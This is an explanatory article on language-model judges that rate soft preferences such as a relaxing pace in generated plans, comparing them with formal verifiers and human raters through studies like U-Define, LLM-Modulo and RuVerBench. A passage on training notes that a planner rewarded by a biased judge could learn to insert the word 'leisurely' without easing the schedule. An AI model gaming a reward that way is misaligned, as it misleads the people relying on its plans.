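# Language models as judges of soft preferences in generated plans, and their agreement with human raters

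## Hard constraints, soft preferences and language-model judges

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, can write plans on request, such as travel itineraries, wedding schedules and research proposals. A plan is a set of steps or activities, usually in order, proposed by a person or program to meet a request. Software can do part of the work of checking whether a plan is good. A program can look up whether a museum opens on Mondays and add up the ticket prices, but it has more trouble assessing whether the day will feel rushed or whether the choices suit the people following the plan. Many developers give that second kind of check to another language model, called a judge, which has been prompted or trained to grade outputs against stated criteria.

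### A two-day trip to Venice

*U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a planning tool of the same name, describes a family of four who want a two-day trip to Venice. The parent in charge adds that the plan must include vegetarian options and should keep a relaxing pace.

The first wish is a hard constraint, a requirement that a plan must meet to be acceptable. If one of the children eats no meat, an itinerary that offers her nothing for dinner is no use, however good the rest is. The second is a soft preference, a wish that an acceptable plan can meet to a greater or lesser degree. The family might put up with a somewhat crowded Saturday to see the Doge's Palace.

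A formal verifier, a program that checks constraints by fixed rules or logic, can check the vegetarian options. It needs two inputs. The first is the plan, rewritten as a series of states (basilica at nine, lunch at half past twelve), with each meal labelled by whether it includes a vegetarian dish. The second is the constraint, rewritten as a formula over those states, which says that every meal must have a vegetarian dish available. The program goes through the states and reports any meal that breaks the rule. If it finds none, the rule holds for the plan as written. The same inputs always give the same answer, and anyone can retrace the steps.

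### Why "relaxing" resists a program

The pace of a trip is hard to check with a formula because there is no agreed definition of a relaxing day. Designers of planning software have each made up their own. Ibáñez-Ruiz, Sebastiá and Onaindia (2017), in *Evaluating the quality of tourist agendas customized to different travel styles*, used two settings, the number of visits (few or many) and the share of the day occupied (high or low). Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Embark Now*, have a language model sort each request under labels such as "slow-paced" and "leisure time". Their system then adjusts the daily schedule settings towards a range that the researchers set by hand for that label. *TripScore* (2025), a scoring scheme for itineraries, lists days that are "neither overpacked nor overly sparse", with "reasonable buffers" for transition and rest, but leaves open what counts as reasonable.

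The right pace also differs between travellers, and some prefer a packed day to a relaxing one. *TREK* (2026), a kit for testing travel-planning models, cites a voluntary online poll of roughly 800 people about "special forces travel", a style of very fast, very cheap trip. About 76% said it appealed to them because it is time-efficient. More than four in five respondents were aged 20 to 22, and people who volunteer for such a poll are probably already keen on the style, so the figure is a poor guide to travellers in general. The right pace also depends on physical stamina. The simulation in *Wide-Horizon Thinking and Simulation-Based Evaluation* (2025) gives each type of traveller a different starting level of stamina. Activities drain it, rest restores it, and a tired traveller sometimes skips the next stop. Parents with two children might be exhausted by mid-afternoon on a schedule that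 a pair of students would find slow.

Pace also depends on the plan as a whole. A program can check meals one at a time, but how tiring an early start is depends on whether it comes before an empty afternoon or after a late dinner. Total cost depends on the whole plan too, but a program can easily calculate it by adding up the costs of the parts. Nobody has a comparable formula for tiredness. A long boat ride, for example, may be restful for the parents but confining for a small child.

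### How far counting goes

None of this puts pace entirely out of a program's reach. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Trip+*, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for travel-planning models, turned the wish for a relaxed pace into rules that a program applies to the timetable. The main ones are these:

| What the program reads off the timetable | 1 point | 0.5 points | 0 points |
|---|---|---|---|
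| Most attractions in one day | 3 or fewer | 4 | 5 or more |
| Longest active day | up to 10 hours | 10 to 12 hours | over 12 hours |
| Earliest start | 08:00 or later | 07:00 to 08:00 | before 07:00 |
| Latest end | 21:00 or earlier | 21:00 to 22:00 | after 22:00 |
| Rest block | present | missing on a day with fewer than 5 attractions | missing on a day with 5 or more |

Suppose the family's first day in Venice runs from nine until six and consists of St Mark's Basilica, the Doge's Palace and a glass workshop on Murano, with an hour's rest at the hotel. That day earns full marks on every line of the rubric. Part of the soft preference has become a rule, so a program can now check something it could not check before.

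The *Trip+* rules do not fully settle how relaxing an agenda is. One of the sample agendas that Ibáñez-Ruiz and colleagues drew up has only two visits, of four hours and two and a half hours, in a ten-hour day without a free minute. Under the rules, two attractions and ten hours both earn full marks, and the missing rest block would lose the agenda at most half a point. Another of their agendas has five visits but leaves much of the day free, and it gets zero because of its attraction count alone. The family would have to decide which of the two is more relaxing. The limits are also a choice, since Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the tourism studies behind their categories do not define the numerical thresholds.

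They also accept that a plan can pass such checks and "still feel tiring, rushed, or uncomfortable". To detect these problems, they use language models that play the traveller and score the itinerary activity by activity. The problems seem to be common. Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview, which had the best overall plan quality in their test, handled dates, hotels, party size and budget reliably, yet 99% of its valid plans had some problem of pace, such as an overly dense schedule or too little rest. The 99% figure partly reflects how strict the researchers' standards are. Even so, meeting the practical requirements is evidently not enough to make a plan enjoyable for a family.

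Softness and difficulty of checking are separate properties, then, and the mathematics of optimisation keeps them apart. Goel, Alimohammadi and Daw (2026), in *ASTOR*, give each preference *i* a violation function vᵢ(x), which is zero when the plan x satisfies the preference and grows as x departs from it. Each hard constraint *j* becomes a condition hⱼ(x) ≤ 0. A solver then looks for the plan that minimises

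f₀(x) + Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ(x), subject to hⱼ(x) ≤ 0 for every j,

where f₀ is a basic objective such as cost and the weight wᵢ expresses how much preference *i* matters. For Venice, v could be the number of attractions beyond three on each day. A fourth church would then make the plan worse by a fixed amount, while a meal without a vegetarian dish would rule the plan out. Where weights seem arbitrary, the user can rank preferences in tiers instead, so that no gain in a lower tier makes up for a loss in a higher one.

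All of this works once somebody has supplied v. Some soft preferences are easy to count, such as a nurse's wish to avoid night shifts, one of the examples in *ASTOR*. *ChinaTravel* (2024), another travel benchmark, also treats soft preferences as quantities to maximise or minimise, and one of the common wishes in its surveys was to visit as many attractions as possible. However, some hard constraints can't be verified by a program from a timetable, such as a parent's insistence that nothing on the trip frighten the children.

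Research on how well models follow instructions uses "hard" and "soft" in another sense. In *VerIF* (2025) and *IFDECORATOR* (2025), code can check a hard constraint, such as length or format, while a soft constraint, such as style or emotional tone, takes judgement. In planning, the words describe what a violation does to the plan. Preferences like a relaxing pace are soft in both senses, and these are the ones developers pass to a judge.

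### Where the two ideas came from

The idea that one valid plan can be better than another predates language models. It comes from automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Gerevini and Long (2006), in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, proposed adding soft constraints to PDDL, the field's standard language for describing problems. They defined a soft constraint as a condition the user would like the plan to satisfy but is prepared to give up, because satisfying it takes too many resources or conflicts with something else. The user attaches a penalty to each soft constraint. In one of their examples, three preferences carry penalties of 10, 5 and 1. A plan that violates the first and third scores 11, which is worse than the score of 6 for a plan that violates the second and third.

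Gerevini and Long graded plans only by their total across preferences. They made no attempt to "distinguish degrees of satisfaction" of a single preference, which was a logical formula that a plan either met or did not. Ibáñez-Ruiz and colleagues later used penalties on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, a tourist who asks for few visits incurs a penalty of 0.33 if the plan includes two of six recommended places, and 0.83 if it includes five. This penalty varies by degree, but it is still based on a count, so a user who wanted a relaxing trip first had to define what that meant for the software.

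Language-model judges grew out of a different problem, grading chat answers. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, wanted to know which chat assistants people preferred. The usual tests were little help because they relied on short answers that a program could mark. One of the researchers' own questions asked for an engaging blog post about a trip to Hawaii, which has no correct version to compare with, and they thought a rule-based marking program would be extremely hard to devise. Human raters could judge the answers, but they were slow and expensive. So Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, to choose the better of two answers or score a single answer.

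The study was influential more for its comparison with human raters than for the grading itself. MT-Bench consisted of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, from writing to mathematics. For these questions, 58 raters, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which of two answers was better. Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors put the same question to two anonymous models and voted for the better reply, gathered around 30,000 votes in a month. On MT-Bench, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human raters 85% of the time, while the raters agreed with one another 81% of the time.

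Those percentages exclude ties. When Zheng and colleagues included them, the two first-turn figures fell to 66% and 63%. Agreement was also lower when the models being compared were similar in quality. When the researchers showed GPT-4's reasoning to human raters who had disagreed with it, the raters found the reasoning reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Zheng and colleagues also tested the method systematically under the name still used for it, "LLM-as-a-judge", and recorded its first known faults, including a tendency to favour an answer for its position or length.

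*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) proposed having critics check the plans that a language model writes. The critics that check correctness must be sound, which rules out language models, but a language model may serve as a critic of style or "preference conformance". Zhai and Awasthi (2025), in *Optimizing LLM-based trip planning*, describe a similar division in a Google Search trip-planning feature, where a language model proposes activities and an algorithm adjusts the plan to fit opening hours and travel times. When asked for lesser-known New York museums without large crowds, the system included the Metropolitan Museum and the Guggenheim without the language model's suggestions, and places such as the New York Transit Museum with them. Language models evidently pick up something about such preferences that a search engine misses, although suggesting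 a quiet museum is easier than grading a finished itinerary. Gao and Wu's survey *LLMs for Human Mobility* (2026) finds that language models are also used to judge how well itineraries fit travellers' preferences.

### A guarantee and an opinion

Of the two checks on the Venice itinerary, only the formal verifier's comes with a guarantee, and that guarantee is relative to the encoding. "Include vegetarian options" might mean a dish at every meal or one suitable restaurant in two days, and the formula can encode only one of these readings. The translation can also go wrong. Lee and colleagues tested a rule that the cook must get at least one snack during the cooking, but the language model that turned it into logic left out the requirement that this happen during the cooking. The resulting formula is true if the snack arrives at any time, so a verifier could check it correctly and still approve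 a plan that breaks the original rule.

A language-model judge offers no such guarantee. Given the itinerary and the words "keep a relaxing pace", it might return four stars out of five and a short explanation. Its developer can narrow the task with a rubric, a written list of criteria that are scored separately, such as whether each day has free time and whether a rest follows the longest walk. Some of these criteria may turn out to be countable, but the others are still matters of opinion. The only way to learn how reliable the judge's opinions are is to have human raters grade the same plans and compare the results, and the raters will not always agree with each other.

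How useful the four stars are to the family therefore depends on how the judge produces its verdict, how well that verdict matches people's ratings, and what anyone can do when the two differ.

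## How a plan checker combines formal verification with a judge

U-Define, the tool behind the Venice example, runs both kinds of check on the same itinerary. The parent marks each constraint as hard or soft when entering it, and this label determines which check the system uses.

### From a typed wish to a verdict

Suppose the parent types "include vegetarian options" and marks it as hard. A language model translates the sentence into linear temporal logic, a notation for stating what must be true over a sequence of states. Its few operators for time include G, which means that something holds in every state, F, which means that it holds sooner or later, and U, which means that one thing holds until another happens. The vegetarian rule could become G(meal → vegetarian_option), which means "in every state, if there is a meal, there is a vegetarian option". A second language model rewrites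 the formula for PRISM, a widely used model checker (a type of formal verifier).

U-Define then translates the formula back into English, and the parent can accept it or delete it and try again. This step is the main protection against a bad translation. However, a language model also writes the English version, so the English could sound right when the formula is wrong.

"Keep a relaxing pace", marked soft, skips all of this. U-Define puts the words into the judge's prompt.

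The parent now asks for a two-day family trip to Venice, and GPT-4 drafts three plans. GPT-4 also translates each plan into the language of the model checker PRISM, which lists the hard rules the plan breaks. GPT-4 is the judge too, and its prompt contains the soft constraints, instructions and some examples. It rates how well each plan fits the soft constraints, from one to five stars, and explains the rating in writing. U-Define then sorts the plans only by number of hard violations, so a two-star plan with no violations ranks above a five-star plan with one. The parent picks a plan and edits the constraints or comments on the result. The planner then revises the plan, using a prompt that includes the hard rules the last attempt broke, and the revised plan goes through the same checks.

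### From sliders to labels

*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the tool, which had no labels and instead gave each rule a strictness slider that went up to 100%. In the paper's example, a family counsellor has to escort relatives to a therapy room without leaving certain pairs of them alone together. The counsellor sets every rule to 100%, gets no workable plan, and lowers one rule to 50%.

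VeriPlan used the slider percentages as weights when it sampled rules to check, so a softer rule was less likely to be checked. If a plan broke a soft rule, the system still accepted the plan and notified the user. Each rule was still a formula that was either true or false, like the preferences in PDDL3, so no slider setting could express that one day in Venice was more relaxing than another.

Twelve people tried VeriPlan with and without its main features. They rated the full system as more useful than the version without sliders, though the difference was only just significant (p = .047). Seven participants valued the sliders for tasks such as scheduling, where priorities shift, but four could not tell what effect a given slider percentage had.

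U-Define replaced the sliders with the two labels and let users write rules freely instead of fitting them to templates. Labels are easier to understand, but Lee and colleagues did not test them against sliders, comparing U-Define only with cut-down versions of itself.

### What users thought of the two checks

In the first U-Define study, 12 everyday users planned a holiday, a wedding or a dinner party. Each used four versions of the system: the full one, one with only hard constraints, one with only soft constraints, and one with neither. The table shows how the full version compared with the other three.

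| Full version compared with | Perceived quality of output | Usefulness | Satisfaction | Rounds of fixing constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither type | higher (p = .0037) | higher (p = .0003) | higher (p = .0052) | fewer (p < .0001) |
| Hard only | no significant difference reported | higher (p = .0074) | higher (p = .0413) | more (p = .0008) |
| Soft only | no significant difference | no significant difference | no significant difference | fewer (p = .0176) |

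People evidently preferred having both hard and soft constraints to having neither. The comparison with the hard-only version also suggests that soft constraints are worth having, but it does not show that the judge's star ratings are, because removing soft constraints took away both a place to tell the planner about a preference and the judge's verdict on the result. The interviews suggest that the verdict mattered less. Five participants found the explanations wordy, full of jargon or "opinion-like", and five others said the explanations had little influence on which plan they chose. One pointed out that they could learn the same things by reading the plan.

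The formal check took about three minutes per run, which discouraged people from experimenting. Six participants were frustrated when the system misread a hard rule or missed a violation, and one said a single rule that it kept missing was a "deal breaker". Participants were more forgiving about soft constraints because they did not expect the system to meet all of them.

Another complaint involved both checks. One participant received a five-star plan that broke hard constraints, and wondered how a plan could earn full marks without meeting every requirement. The rating may have been correct in a narrow sense, because the stars measure how well a plan fits the soft constraints. A day in Venice can be restful even if it includes no vegetarian food. But most people would take five stars as a rating of the whole plan.

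In the second study, six professionals, including an interior designer and a construction superintendent with 32 years' experience, each planned a task from their own work. The study had no comparison version, so it offers impressions rather than measured effects. The professionals relied on hard constraints and often left the soft ones blank. Many of their rules, such as a $3,500 budget or a permit that takes a month, did not suit temporal logic, and verification failed more often than it had for the everyday users. One professional dismissed the judge's explanations as "providing uninvited opinions". Two wanted to see the list of violations before the plan so they could decide whether to read further.

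Lee and colleagues tested only the translators separately from the rest of the system. They compared 36 translated rules with the first author's own versions and found an average similarity of 83.12%. For the steps of three plans converted into PRISM's language, the similarity was 97.4%. Both figures are based on how many characters must change to turn one text into the other, which is a weak guide to meaning because dropping a "not" sign changes only one character but reverses the rule.

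Nobody compared the judge's stars with human ratings of the same plans. The only evidence on the stars' accuracy comes from users, who said the stars often did not match their own judgement. The researchers therefore advise against simple quality scores until better methods exist. They recommend showing users exactly which constraints a plan meets or breaks, and how they might change the plan or the rules.

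### Critics of correctness and critics of style

U-Define divides the work in a similar way to LLM-Modulo (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024), in which language models can criticise a plan's style but not its correctness. LLM-Modulo's controller combines the critics' feedback into a new prompt, and the model that drafted the plan generates a new one. The correctness critics must be sound, meaning that they never approve a plan that breaks the rules they check. A plan counts as valid once all the correctness critics approve it, so a style critic can lead to changes but cannot make an invalid plan count as valid.

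Kambhampati and colleagues did not let language models check correctness because the models of the time did it poorly. GPT-4 was as bad at checking solutions to map-colouring puzzles as at finding them, and its results got worse when it criticised its own solutions, because it failed to recognise the correct ones. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a similar weakness with travel plans in *Systematic Analysis of LLM Contributions to Planning*. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2.5 judged the plans' validity correctly 45.5% and 48.9% of the time, on a balanced set where guessing would give 50%. They did slightly better, at 55% and 58%, when asked which of two plans was closer to being correct. Models have improved a great deal since then, but their judgments of correctness are still not guaranteed to be right.

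*Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (Gundawar, Verma and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to TravelPlanner, a benchmark of travel requests with a database of flights, hotels and restaurants. GPT-4-Turbo alone produced a fully valid itinerary for 4.4% of 180 requests, compared with 20.6% when it received up to ten rounds of criticism.

The system's "style critics" were the benchmark's commonsense rules, such as choosing a variety of restaurants, and ordinary code checked every one of them, so this is not evidence that language models make good critics of style. The researchers did ask GPT-4-Turbo to write the critics' code, and the programs typically needed only small corrections. For the parts of a preference that can be counted, writing code may be a better use of a language model than judging, because a person can inspect the program once, whereas a language model judge produces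 a new judgment for every plan.

### Early critics of robot behaviour

In robotics, a model did act as a critic of style. Guan, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Task Success is not Enough*, filmed household tasks that succeeded in an undesirable way, such as handing someone scissors with the points towards them. They then asked GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, to point out what was wrong. In 114 test cases, it found 69% of the faults that humans had marked, and 62% of its criticisms were accurate. Its biggest weakness was finding fault with videos of good behaviour, which it did 94% of the time.

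The model seemed able to judge what people dislike but had trouble recognizing what was happening in the videos. Many of its mistaken criticisms described events that had not happened. When humans told it which events these were, the accuracy of its criticisms rose to 98% and it passed 98% of the good videos, although it then found only 63% of the faults. When written descriptions replaced the videos, GPT-4 located and explained the fault in 110 of the 114 cases. This test was easier because the person writing the description had already picked out what mattered.

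These results are from January 2024, so they are weak evidence of how well current models interpret video. They are mildly encouraging for written plans, since an itinerary is already text. A judge could still misread a timetable, but the same remedy would apply. If the judge reports that Saturday has no break, a program can check the timetable before the planner changes anything.

### What a wrong verdict costs

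The harm from such mistakes depends on how the system uses the verdict. U-Define mainly uses the stars to inform the user, and mistakes do the least harm there. If the judge rates a frantic Saturday as relaxing, the parent can read the plan and disagree, though they lose some time and some trust in the tool. Users are less able to catch mistakes when the judge has information they lack. A parent who has never been to Venice may not realise how tiring its bridges are with a pushchair.

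A system can also use the verdict to rank candidates, so only their order matters. Giving every plan one star too many doesn't change the order, but a judge that favours plans with longer descriptions might put the wrong plan on top. If the system shows only the winner, the family never finds out about the better plan. Guan and colleagues also had GPT-4V compare videos in pairs, and it preferred the good video to the bad one 95.6% of the time. When both videos were good or both were bad, it always rated one perfect and the other flawed. Choosing arbitrarily between two equally good plans does the family little harm, but they should not believe the reasons given for the choice.

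A judge's errors do more harm when its criticism goes back to the planner for revision. A fault the judge misses stays in the plan, and a false alarm may lead the planner to spoil something that was fine. In *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025) had a judge look for unnecessary and missing steps in records of household tasks, while a second model made the changes. With DeepSeek-R1 making the changes, o4-mini caught 90% of the errors, but one in five of its complaints was wrong. As a judge, DeepSeek-R1 raised almost no false alarms but missed about a third of the errors. In a task to set the dinner table, a judge wrongly flagged picking up a plate for a second time, which was a necessary step. In the Venice example, a similar failure would occur if the judge found the day too full and the planner responded by cutting the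 only lunch the vegetarian child can eat.

It is also hard to know when to stop the loop. In the household study, 96.5% of the sequences settled within three rounds, but this only means that the judge had no more objections. A critic like GPT-4V, which objected to nearly everything, would have kept the loop going until it hit a limit.

In *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o-mini fixed more meeting schedules when it was told what was wrong than when it was told only that a time didn't work. Giving it one specific error helped about as much as giving it the full list. A comment such as "there is no rest after the Doge's Palace" would therefore help a planner much more than a rating of three stars out of five.

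A judge's errors do the most harm in training, where its score serves as a reward that shapes the planner. Hariharan and colleagues plan a related use, as they want robots to imitate their cleaned-up task records. A consistent error in training affects every plan the model later writes, whereas a wrong verdict shown to a user affects only one, and the people who receive the later plans never see the verdicts that shaped them. If the judge gives higher scores to plans that contain the word "leisurely", the planner can learn to add the word without making the schedule any less crowded.

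### Checking feasibility first

The plan with broken rules got five stars partly because nothing checked its hard constraints before the judge rated it. The usual solution is a feasibility gate, which removes plans that break hard constraints before anyone scores their quality. The *TripScore* scheme for itineraries has one. In the notation used earlier, a plan x gets a score only if hⱼ(x) ≤ 0 for every j.

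Adding the two results together instead can rank a plan that breaks a hard rule above one that meets them all. Suppose the share of hard rules met and the star rating each count for half of the total. A plan that lacks the required vegetarian dinner but meets the other nine rules and earns five stars gets 0.45 + 0.50 = 0.95. A plan that meets all ten rules and earns four stars gets 0.50 + 0.40 = 0.90.

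U-Define's ranking avoids this mistake, because no number of stars can make up for a violation. But plans with violations still appear on the screen with their stars, and if all three plans break a rule, the least bad one is ranked first.

The order of checks within the gate also matters. In both travel-planning versions of LLM-Modulo, a program first checks that the plan is in a readable format, since the other critics cannot process it otherwise. TravelPlanner's own evaluator, which *HiMAP-Travel* (2026) also uses, automatically fails a plan on its hard constraints if information is missing or does not match the database. This makes sense because the cost of a hotel that doesn't exist can't be calculated. The judge comes last, which also avoids grading plans that will be rejected. In U-Define, this order would make users wait longer for the judge's star ratings, because the judge is quick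 but the model checker takes three minutes.

A plan revised after the judge's criticism has to pass formal verification again, because a change that makes the trip more relaxing may break a hard constraint, such as a vegetarian lunch. *TriFlow* (2025), a travel planner that puts feasibility first, goes further by preventing later steps of itinerary assembly from breaking constraints the plan already satisfies. With this staged approach, the share of TravelPlanner itineraries within budget rose from 4–10% to over 95%.

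A strict gate can leave the user without a plan. On the benchmark *WorldTravel* (2026), only about a third of GPT-5.2's plans were feasible, even with all the information supplied as text. Three independent drafts, each with a one-in-three chance of passing, would all fail (2/3)³ ≈ 30% of the time. Drafts for the same request probably tend to fail together, which would raise that figure. *WorldTravel*'s tasks are much harder than planning two days in Venice, but *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* (2026) also criticises an earlier system's strict gate for handling partly satisfied constraints inflexibly. A better design returns the rejected plan to the planner with a list of the broken rules. If the revised plans keep failing, the system can ask the parent whether one of the hard constraints is really a preference.

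A mistranslated rule, like the one about the cook's snack, can also let a bad plan pass the formal check, or discard a good one before the family sees it. Translation remains difficult. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2026) added one-sentence constraints to standard planning problems, and the performance of four reasoning models fell by half. *Soteria* (2026), a system that verifies a software agent's plan before the agent acts, had no violations of its formal rules in testing, but people still have to validate those rules.

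Some rules cannot be fully expressed in the logic. Lee and colleagues suggest verifying whatever part can be and labelling the rest as a heuristic check, so that users know what the system has not proved. The Venice family would then see that the model checker had verified the vegetarian meals, but that only a language model had judged whether anything in the plan would frighten the children.

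## Turning a preference into criteria and a score

U-Define passes the parent's words, "keep a relaxing pace", to the judge unchanged, so the judge has to interpret them every time. A developer can settle some of the meaning beforehand by splitting the preference into smaller questions for the judge, or into quantities that a program can count. This makes the verdict easier to check but can lose some of what the parent meant.

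### From one question to a list, and from a list to a count

In the simplest version, the judge rates how relaxing a plan is from one to five. The judge can take anything about the plan into account, such as its only free hour being at seven in the morning. But nobody has defined what a four means, so different judges interpret it differently.

In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical research questions, the Spearman correlation between language-model judges was only 0.35 when they scored answers on a few broad dimensions. (The correlation is 1 when two judges put the answers in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated.) It rose to 0.82 when every judge used the same checklist, fixed for each question before grading began. The researchers had not yet compared the judges with human experts, so the increase is evidence that the judges became more consistent but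 not that they became more accurate.

For the Venice trip, a rubric might split "relaxing" into four yes/no items. A program could count something in place of most of them:

| Yes/no item for the judge | What a program could count instead | What the count misses |
|---|---|---|
| Does each day include a real rest? | A gap of at least 60 minutes between activities | Whether the family spends the gap queuing for a boat |
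| Is the walking manageable for the children? | Kilometres on foot per day | Steps, bridges and crowds |
| Can the family run late without spoiling the day? | Minutes to spare before each timed booking | Whether the parents will fret about the booking anyway |
| Do demanding visits alternate with easy ones? | Nothing, until someone labels each visit | Which visits these particular children find demanding |

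Suppose the judge answers yes to the first three items and no to the last, because the Doge's Palace comes straight after St Mark's Basilica. The parent can see why the plan lost a point and disagree with that one answer without rejecting the others.

The list doesn't record how well a plan meets each item, though. A plan with one free hour and a plan with a free afternoon both get a yes for rest. The judges in *OpenBioRQ* could give half a point for a partly met criterion, which recovers a little of the difference. The list also treats each item separately, so a day can pass all four and still be exhausting if the rest comes at five o'clock and the children have been up since six. It also omits anything its author didn't think of, such as the August heat.

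Counting is stricter still, since a plan with a 59-minute gap fails a 60-minute minimum. How well a count captures the preference depends on the item. Minutes to spare before a booking are close to what the parent means by being able to run late, but kilometres on foot are a poor measure of manageable walking in a city with hundreds of bridges. It makes sense to have the program check the items where the count is close to the intended meaning and leave the others to the judge.

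Someone also has to decide how to combine the answers. The simplest score is the share of items that pass, which gives this plan three out of four and counts a daily rest as much as a well-ordered pair of museums. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a scheme that records points for good features and deductions for faults separately. This would distinguish a restful day with one frantic transfer from a mediocre day with no faults. Nguyen (2026), in *Towards a Reliable and Practical Eval Pipeline*, learns from data how to combine the answers.

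### Who writes the list

The parent knows the family best but may not be able to say in advance what "relaxing" involves. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, saw this difficulty in nine professionals who used language models at work. The participants had to check how well a model had picked out the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. A tool called EvalGen suggested criteria written by GPT-4, which the participants could edit. They then gave some outputs a thumbs up or down, and the tool searched for code or judge prompts that reproduced their grades.

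The participants' criteria changed as they graded, an effect that Shankar and colleagues named "criteria drift". Two participants required entities to be proper nouns, and at first they failed any output containing even one entity that wasn't. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Others added criteria when they saw a kind of mistake they hadn't imagined. One participant admitted to giving bad grades to outputs that seemed fine, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

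The same wording also meant different things to different people. Everyone had a rule against entities with hashtags. One participant wanted the model to ignore "#Nike" altogether, and another wanted it to list "Nike" without the symbol. The tool gave both the same code, which looked for the hashtag character and matched only the second person's grades.

This was a small study of one dry task, but a parent planning a holiday seems at least as likely to change their mind. They might ask for rest, receive a plan with a free afternoon in the hotel, and realise they wanted to sit in a square with an ice cream. It can help to have the parent grade a few draft plans before settling the rubric. If the rubric changes later, the judge has to regrade the earlier plans to keep the scores comparable.

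Experts can write more careful criteria, but this takes a lot of work. The survey of rubrics cites HealthBench, a test of medical conversations for which physicians wrote 48,562 yes/no criteria. A travel agent won't do that much work for one family's weekend, but could write a general rubric for trips with young children, and the parent could strike out whatever doesn't apply.

A language model can write a rubric for each request at almost no cost, and *AutoChecklist* (2026), an open-source library, includes ten ready-made configurations for doing so. Eight of the nine people who tried EvalGen were pleasantly surprised by how well its suggestions matched what they wanted. The best way to generate items is less clear. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, had GPT-4o write nearly 23,000 items by six methods,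 and none was consistently best across judges and tasks.

Furuhashi and colleagues also found that many items with little relation to human scores resembled items that people had written. They take this as a sign that human grading may be inconsistent. Another possible explanation is that some sensible items, such as "Does the plan include lunch?", don't separate good answers from bad because nearly every answer passes.

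### Yes/no items against five-point scales

*A scalable framework for evaluating health language models* (Metwally and McDuff, 2025) describes how Google researchers changed the way raters evaluate answers to health questions. They broke broad rating questions with graded answers, such as five-point scales, into many narrow yes/no items. Raters agreed with one another significantly more on the yes/no items. The full list was too long for people to complete, so Gemini picked out the items relevant to each answer. Gemini judged relevance correctly only 77% of the time, but the shortened list kept the gain in agreement and took raters about half as long as the original scales.

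The yes/no items were also better at detecting a drop in quality. For 141 people with conditions such as diabetes, high cholesterol or severe obesity, a model wrote one answer using the person's health data and another without it. An automated judge using yes/no items consistently scored the answer written without the data lower. With graded scales, the difference was smaller and sometimes absent.

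These results probably make the format look slightly better than it is. An average over many questions tends to be steadier than one rating, whatever the answer options are. Health answers are also suited to factual questions, such as whether the answer mentions a particular blood result, while "manageable for the children" is harder to define. Metwally and McDuff accept that the finer distinctions of a graded scale are sometimes useful. But the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of language models, explains that its developers tried to define five levels for every criterion and used yes/no where the distinctions were so fine that even experts struggled to apply them.

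Furuhashi and colleagues are more sceptical about checklists. They had eight models judge answers with a checklist, without one, and with one only where a judge's repeated verdicts conflicted. This selective use produced a statistically significant improvement in 20 of 48 combinations of model and checklist method when the judge chose the better of two answers, but in none when it scored a single answer from one to five. The human experts in the single-answer data agreed only modestly with one another (correlations of 0.35 and 0.52), so the judges had no very clear target to match. Even so, these results don't justify assuming that adding a checklist makes a one-to-five rating more accurate.

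A developer who wants a graded scale has to choose its length. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* by Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), 12 graduate students and six models scored the same 150 items on three scales. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores are identical and falls if one set is consistently higher. The correlation between the average human score and the average model score was 0.853 on a scale of 0 to 5, 0.840 on 0 to 100, and 0.805 on 0 to 10. These differences are small, and the 0-to-10 scale produced the highest agreement on the chat questions from MT-Bench.

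Agreement depended far more on what the judges were grading than on the scale. On the 0-to-5 scale, agreement between humans and models was around 0.9 for toxicity and similarity of meaning, but 0.52 for MT-Bench. On the open-ended tasks, the models also agreed with one another much less than the students did. Part of that gap may reflect the size of the two panels, since an average over 12 raters is steadier than an average over six. Judging the pace of a holiday is much more like the open-ended tasks, so a parent can't count on a better scale to make up for a vague question.

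### How reliably judges check a single item

A developer who uses a rubric also needs to know whether the judge marks each item correctly. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuVerBench, a benchmark that tests this. Each of its 2,458 cases consists of a model's output, one yes/no rubric item and a human label for whether the output meets the item. The output is a research report in 1,615 cases and the full record of a coding agent's work in the other 843. The reports average 7,100 tokens (words or parts of words), and the coding records average 49,400.

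Two groups of people independently labelled every case and agreed on 90.4% of them. The researchers rechecked the rest against the evidence. The work took about 500 hours.

The scores are balanced accuracies, the average of two rates: the share of satisfied items that the judge passes and the share of unsatisfied items that it fails. This matters because 698 of the 843 coding items were satisfied. A judge that always said yes would be right 83% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing. Some of the 18 models scored as follows, next to the average of the two human groups:

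| Judge | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 51.6 | 61.7 |
| Human groups (average) | 94.5 | 90.5 |

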